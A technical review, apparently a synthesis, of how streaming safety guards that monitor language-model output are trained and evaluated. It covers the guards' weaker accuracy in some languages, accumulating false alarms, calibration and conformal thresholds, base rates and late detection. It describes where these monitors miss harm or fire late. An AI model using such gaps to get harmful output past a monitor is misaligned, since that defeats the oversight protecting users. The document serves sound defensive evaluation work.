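The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 gives the clearest evidence that a guard's accuracy depends on the language. Its test contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6 per cent of the harmful responses in English and 22.2 per cent in Hindi, and its F1 was 87.1 in English and 64.2 in Hindi. Its training data also covered 17 languages, so training on a language doesn't guarantee good results in it.

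The guard's small size may be part of the reason. On responses from the same benchmark, Qwen's smallest streaming guard scored 7.3 points lower on a group of eight less common languages than on English, while its largest scored only 2.3 points lower.

Qwen's team translated its texts into 15 additional languages. Translation preserves the label on a whole response, but it can move the onset because word order changes. A team that constructed the onset by joining a safe part to a harmful part could translate the two parts separately and keep the join. Lenin and colleagues haven't tried this. They also note that each of their training examples is in a single language, so text that switches between languages is only partly covered.

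### The minimum for a training set

The table lists what a team needs at the least, and whether each item rests on measurement or on reasoning.

| What the team needs | Basis | Evidence or argument |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy on what counts as harmful | reasoning | Judges need a common standard. Policy differences played a part in 18 per cent of 3,107 benchmark errors that Lenin and colleagues reviewed. |
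| Labels for prefixes as well as for finished responses | measurement | Ordinary classifiers raised many more false alarms on prefixes in Li and colleagues' tests. |
| Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts | measurement | Adding safe labels without unsafe counterparts cost HaloGuard 17 points of recall. |
| The same author for both answers in a pair | measurement, but indirect | With different authors, HaloGuard's gains on matched pairs barely carried over to benchmarks. |
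| Many authors across the pairs | reasoning | Otherwise the guard may work only on one model's style. |
| Unsafe answers that begin safely | measurement for the need, reasoning for the share | HaloGuard's base guard fired too early without them. Nobody has tested whether half is the right share. |
| Harmless text on alarming subjects | measurement | Such examples made Anthropic's first classifiers over 40 per cent more robust. |
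| Similar lengths for safe and unsafe answers, including very short ones | reasoning | Length can otherwise reveal the verdict. |
| Examples and a separate test for each language | measurement for the test, reasoning for the examples | HaloGuard's miss rate was nearly five times as high in Hindi as in English. |
| A sample of labels that people have checked | reasoning | Judge models from one family may share the same mistakes. |
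| Roughly 10,000 responses for a small guard that reads hidden states | measurement, from one case | *Kelp* reports an F1 of 92.5 on S-Eval prompts after training on about 9,000 examples from that collection. A guard for more varied traffic probably needs more. |

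## Measuring false alarms and late detection

Developers need to measure the right things to tell whether better labels and training texts have improved a guard. This is harder for a streaming guard than for a full-response moderator, because a streaming guard judges each response hundreds of times. It can cut off a good answer after a single wrong judgement, or detect a harmful one too late to matter.

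### How token errors add up

Suppose a guard stops a response as soon as one token gets a high score, and it wrongly gives high scores to 0.01 per cent of the tokens in harmless text. If these errors are independent, the guard stops 4.9 per cent of harmless 500-token responses and 18 per cent of harmless 2,000-token responses.

Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text. A guard that misclassifies a passage about overdoses will probably keep doing so token after token until the subject changes. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, the same error rate produces one run in every 200,000 tokens, and the guard stops only about 0.25 per cent of 500-token responses. The error rate per token is therefore a poor predictor of how many responses a guard will interrupt.

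Errors also cluster at certain positions. In the intermediate guard that Lenin and colleagues examined, the first three tokens of a response accounted for over a third of false positives. If every token of a 500-token response were equally likely to set off the alarm, the first three would account for about 0.6 per cent.

Developers have to measure false alarms per response, using the decision rule they intend to deploy. The length of the test responses also matters, because a guard that wrongly flags occasional phrases will interrupt long answers more often than short ones. A guard that reacts mainly to the prompt will interrupt both about equally often.

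A conversation may contain many responses, which makes a false alarm more likely than in a single response. At a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent per response, a guard whose errors are independent would wrongly interrupt 4.9 per cent of ten-response conversations. If the errors cluster by subject, it would interrupt fewer conversations but repeatedly interrupt the same people, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses every day.

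### What a perfect forecast would guarantee

Checking repeatedly doesn't have to produce more and more false alarms. Suppose the risk score S equals the true probability, given the prompt and the whole prefix, that the response will end unsafe if nobody intervenes. The system stops the first time S reaches a threshold c. Then at least a share c of the stopped responses would have ended unsafe:

1. Take all the responses that the system stops at one particular prefix. By the definition of S, a share S of them would have ended unsafe, and S is at least c.
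2. The decision to stop there depends only on the prefix, which already determines all the earlier scores. It therefore can't favour some continuations of that prefix over others.
3. The system stops each response at most once, so the stopped responses divide into groups by prefix. The unsafe share is at least c in every group, and therefore also in all of them together.

In symbols,

P(ends unsafe | stopped) = E[S at the moment of stopping | stopped] ≥ c.

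A correct forecast can't drift upwards on average, because the current score already equals the average of the possible next scores. If the score is 0.1, it has at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 0.8, no matter how many checks the guard makes. This bound is a form of Ville's inequality, which statisticians use in sequential testing, where they check accumulating data repeatedly and may stop at any point.

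This guarantee implies the limit on interrupted safe responses that Einbinder and colleagues proved, because the system can't stop more unsafe responses than there are.

The guarantee also holds for a rule that requires two high scores in a row, or a set number in total, as long as the score is at least c when the system stops. It can fail for a rule that averages recent scores, because the latest score may have dropped below c.

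A perfect forecast reaches 1 by the end of every unsafe response, so it never misses one. But it may not reach the threshold until the last token, which is too late to stop the response.

### Why real scores lose the guarantee

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of prefixes that lead to unsafe responses, so that 30 per cent of the prefixes that score 0.3 do. Training data has a higher share of unsafe responses than live traffic, which usually makes scores too high, as it does with inherited labels. If half the training responses are unsafe but only one in 1,000 live responses is, fewer than 1 per cent of the live prefixes that score 0.9 will lead to an unsafe response.

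*PGuard* shows that scores for different harms can be far from a common scale. The developers used held-out data to choose a separate threshold for each kind of harm. For text responses, the gated version for Qwen3.5-9B flags unauthorised legal advice at a score of 0.10 but the corruption of minors only at 0.96. The developers may want to be stricter about some harms than others, but they would probably not choose these two thresholds if the scores were true probabilities.

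Boundary labels also undermine the guarantee because they describe only the text so far. A score of 0.6 then reflects uncertainty about whether that text is unsafe, and training doesn't tie the score to how the response ends. For example, a scam quoted as a warning may look unsafe before the response is finished, even though the full response is acceptable.

A calibrated forecast can become wrong when the generator changes, as the synthesis opening showed. If a guard has learned a risk of 0.70 from one generator and the threshold is 0.7, it will also stop a safer generator whose real risk is 0.15. Only 15 per cent of those stops will be justified. A model update or new operator instructions can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

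StreamGuardBench, the benchmark from *Kelp*, avoids such a mismatch by using the protected model's own responses, but it isn't suited to checking forecasts. *Kelp* turned off random sampling to make the responses reproducible, so each prompt has only one response. Checking a forecast of 0.3 requires many continuations of the same or similar prefixes.

### Calibrated at every token, and still wrong

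Huang and colleagues measured the calibration of their guard, ProbGuard, at several prefix lengths. They used the Brier score and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual risk across groups of predictions with similar scores. Both were generally lower at the longest prefixes than at the shortest, with small fluctuations in between.

This is useful evidence, but good calibration at each length doesn't guarantee anything about responses stopped at their first high score. Suppose 10 of 100 responses will end unsafe. At every token, a guard gives 0.5 to the same two responses, one unsafe and one safe, and about 0.09 to the other 98. The scores are calibrated at every token, because one of the two responses scored 0.5 ends unsafe, and so do 9 of the other 98.

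If the guard instead gives a high score to a different safe response at each token, a threshold of 0.5 stops 20 safe responses and one unsafe response within 20 tokens, so only about 5 per cent of the stops are justified. The guarantee fails because each score doesn't use the evidence from earlier tokens. A forecast based on the whole prefix would reflect that only the unsafe response keeps getting high scores.

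A direct test would let the generator finish each response without intervention after the alarm and count how many end unsafe. With a threshold of 0.8 and 200 alarms, at least about 160 responses should end unsafe if the scores are accurate probabilities, with a standard error of up to 6.

### Setting a threshold without trusting the scores

An operator can limit false alarms even if the scores aren't probabilities. The method needs a sample of safe responses, which the guard scores from beginning to end:

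1. Collect 1,999 safe responses from the generator that the guard will monitor, none of them used in training.
2. Record the highest score that each response receives.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-highest of these peaks, and stop a new response only if its score goes above that.

If a new safe response comes from the same source, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 2,000 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/2,000, or 0.5 per cent. Because the method uses the peak of each whole response, it accounts for repeated checks and correlated errors.

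This is the basic idea of conformal methods, which set thresholds from ranked examples instead of a model's confidence estimates. The 0.5 per cent is an average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample may give a somewhat higher rate. A related method, Learn then Test, accepts a threshold only if the sample gives strong statistical evidence that its error rate is below the limit. *C-SafeGen*, which presents a "certified" streaming guardrail, cites both Learn then Test and conformal risk control.

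Einbinder and colleagues set their filter's threshold in a similar way. Such methods can control false alarms, but how much harm the guard detects still depends on how good its scores are, as the comparison in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* indicated. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies calibration to the related problem of predicting how many responses a model can generate for a prompt before one is unsafe.

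If the traffic changes, the ranking argument no longer holds and the operator has to collect a new sample. Even when the argument holds, it limits only the share of safe responses that the guard stops. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common unsafe responses are.

### Rare harm and many false alarms

Suppose a service produces a million responses, of which 0.1 per cent are unsafe. A guard with 95 per cent recall catches 950 of the 1,000 unsafe responses. With a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

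The same guard looks very different on a typical test set. The six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used contain between 16.7 and 57.4 per cent unsafe responses. This table keeps the recall and the false positive rate fixed and changes only the share of unsafe responses:

| Unsafe responses | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are correct (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
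| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| 1 in 6 | 158,333 | 4,167 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0 | 27.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

A guard can therefore score an F1 of 97 on a balanced benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms in use. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct.

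Many test sets are too small to confirm a rate that low. The version of XSTest that Lenin's team used has 446 responses, of which about 368 are safe. A guard with no false alarms on those responses could still have a true rate of up to 0.8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. HaloGuard 2.0 has a false positive rate of 0.0 per cent on HarmBench, but this was measured on 200 safe responses, so its true rate could be up to 1.5 per cent. A team needs about 3,000 safe responses with no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

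Misses are even harder to find in live traffic. In the example, the guard misses 50 unsafe responses among the 994,055 it didn't flag. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. Teams therefore need a collection with many unsafe responses to estimate recall, and a large sample of ordinary responses to estimate false alarms.

### Stress tests and ordinary traffic

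False positive rates from safety benchmarks don't carry over to a product either. HaloGuard 2.0 flags 14.3 per cent of safe responses across its six benchmarks. The rate in ordinary use would surely be much lower, because these benchmarks contain many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

*PGuard* compares guards on two stress tests of harmless requests that sound dangerous (XSTest and OR-Bench) and on two collections of more ordinary text (Alpaca and WildChat). These are the percentages of responses that each guard flagged:

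| | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | 6.3 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion (full-response moderator) | 21.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| NExT-Guard, Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| PGuard with gated memory, Qwen3.5-9B | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 4.7 |

NExT-Guard flags over a hundred times as many responses on XSTest as on Alpaca. It looks better than the Streaming Content Monitor on Alpaca but far worse on XSTest. Rankings also differ between stress tests, with PolyGuard doing better than the Streaming Content Monitor on OR-Bench but much worse on XSTest.

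Evaluations need both kinds of test because a small share of difficult questions can cause most of the false alarms. If 1 per cent of a product's traffic resembles XSTest and the rest resembles Alpaca, NExT-Guard would flag about 1 per cent of all harmless responses, and more than half of these false alarms would come from the traffic that resembles XSTest.

The false positive rates on WildChat may be too high, because *PGuard* treats the whole collection as benign and real conversations include some harmful responses. If 1 per cent of the responses were unsafe and Qwen's guard caught them all, its actual false positive rate would be about 0.9 per cent instead of 1.9. Anthropic's refusal rates on live traffic have the same problem.

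Results also vary between tests with the same name, which probably explains why Qwen's guard has two such different false positive rates on XSTest. The percentages from Kavumba and colleagues are consistent with a set of 368 safe responses, and those in *PGuard* with about 2,100, so the teams almost certainly used different responses to the XSTest prompts. With 368 responses, a rate of 4.6 per cent means 17 false alarms and has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so small differences between guards on this set mean very little.

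### Three ways to measure lateness

Researchers describe the timing of an alarm by the share of the response the guard had seen, by the number of tokens since the onset, or by sorting alarms into on time, late and missed. These measures can give very different impressions of the same alarm. Suppose a response of 400 tokens turns harmful at token 201, in a sentence that ends at token 230. The last column gives the harmful tokens a user sees if the display doesn't wait for the guard and the system stops at the alarm:

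| Alarm after token | Share of response seen (%) | Tokens from onset to alarm | Category | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −181 | on time | 0 |
| 203 | 50.8 | 2 | on time | 3 |
| 230 | 57.5 | 29 | on time | 30 |
| 231 | 57.8 | 30 | late | 31 |
| 400 | 100 | 199 | late | 200 |
| none | – | – | missed | 200 |

The alarm at token 20 looks best when judged by the share of the response seen before the alarm, though the guard may have reacted only to the prompt. That share also depends on text that comes after the alarm. If the full response were 800 tokens long instead of 400, the alarm at token 230 would come after 29 per cent of it instead of 57.5 per cent, although the user would have seen the same text.

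*PGuard* leaves out missed responses, which adds another distortion. Suppose a guard flags 80 of 100 unsafe responses within the first tenth and the other 20 later. If raising the threshold makes the guard miss those 20, the share of detected responses flagged within the first tenth improves from 80 to 100 per cent, even though the guard has become worse.

Counting tokens from the onset is more informative, if annotators can agree on where the harm begins. Averages can still mislead, because an alarm 40 tokens early and one 40 tokens late average to a delay of zero. They can mislead even when no alarm is early. One guard might always fire 5 tokens after the onset, while another fires at the onset in 95 per cent of cases and 100 tokens later in the rest. Both have an average delay of 5 tokens, but a 25-token buffer would hide all the harmful text with the first guard and let some through in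 5 per cent of cases with the second.

Sorting alarms into on time, late and missed accounts for misses, but it doesn't show how much harmful text came before the alarm. Kavumba and colleagues set the limit for an on-time alarm at the end of the first unsafe sentence, because such sentences often begin with neutral words and the annotations don't mark the exact token where the harm starts. A user may therefore read a complete harmful sentence before an "on-time" alarm. An alarm one token past the limit is counted as late, the same as one at the end of the response.

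### What QwenGuardTest leaves out

Kavumba's team used this classification on the timing set of QwenGuardTest. All 813 responses in the set are unsafe, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Precision is therefore always 100 per cent, which makes the F1 score misleadingly high. StreamGuard, for example, has a recall of 95.1 per cent but an F1 of 97.5.

In 91 per cent of the 813 responses, the first sentence is already unsafe, so the harm begins later in only about 73. StreamGuard was on time in 92.6 per cent of all the responses, and was late or missed the harm in about 60. Depending on how many of those 60 were among the 73, it could have been on time for as few as 13 of the 73 (18 per cent) or for all of them.

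A separate figure for those 73 responses would help, but it would still count premature alarms as successes. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a guard that flags an innocent word in any of the first four is still scored as on time. A test also needs safe responses with similar openings, as in the matched pairs built for HaloGuard 2.0, to show whether the guard detected the harm itself.

### Errors in the labels and in the choice of thresholds

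Some of a guard's apparent errors are due to wrong labels in the benchmark. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed about 600 of them (19.4 per cent) to wrong labels. They considered two-thirds of the errors genuine. Some errors had more than one cause. The reviewers were the guard's developers and judged the cases by their own policy, so an independent team might have blamed the labels less often.

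Reviewing only the cases where the guard disagrees with the label also biases the correction in the guard's favour. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 responses has 50 wrong labels, and a guard disagrees with 200 labels, including 40 of the wrong ones. Correcting those 40 reduces the guard's errors from 200 to 160. But the guard agreed with the other 10 wrong labels, so the true count is 170. A fair review has to include a sample of the cases where the guard and the label agree.

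Wrong labels also limit how low a false positive rate a test can measure. If 1 per cent of the responses labelled safe are really unsafe, a perfect guard will appear to have a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The rate in the base-rate example was 0.5 per cent, and a team that wants to measure a rate that low needs people to recheck the flagged responses.

Choosing thresholds on the test data makes a guard look better than it is. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised their average F1 by about three points, which was more than their guard's lead over Qwen's best streaming guard. They used one rule for all six benchmarks because requests in deployment aren't labeled with the benchmark they resemble.

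A search for the best rule can also favour rules that require a long run of high scores. These do well on benchmarks whose unsafe responses are long, but they can't fire on a harmful answer of two or three tokens. Most test sets have so few of these answers that missing them hardly affects F1. For its English guard, Lenin's team therefore considered only rules that could fire on a response of one to three tokens.

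### Figures an evaluation should report

Developers should fix the decision rule before the test and use it for every reported result. Otherwise they can report a low false positive rate from one threshold and early alarms from another.

| Figure | What readers need to interpret it |
|---|---|
| False positive rate per response on ordinary traffic | The number and length of the responses, the margin of error, and how the team identified unsafe ones |
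| False positive rate on each stress test | Which responses the team used, with no averaging across ordinary traffic |
| Miss rate per response | Separate results for harm that begins at once and harm that begins later |
| Correct and false alarms per million responses | The assumed share of unsafe responses, preferably with a higher and a lower alternative |
| Harmful tokens shown before the stop | The median and the 95th percentile, with misses counted to the end of the response, and the guard's delay and any buffer included |
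| Alarms before the onset, and on safe responses to the same prompts | Whether the guard forecasts harm or detects harm already present |
| Share of stopped responses that would have ended unsafe | The generator that finished them, and the threshold; essential for a guard that claims to forecast risk |
| Label errors | The result of a review that covers agreements as well as disagreements |
| Origin of the thresholds | The data used to choose them, and whether any of it reappears in the test |
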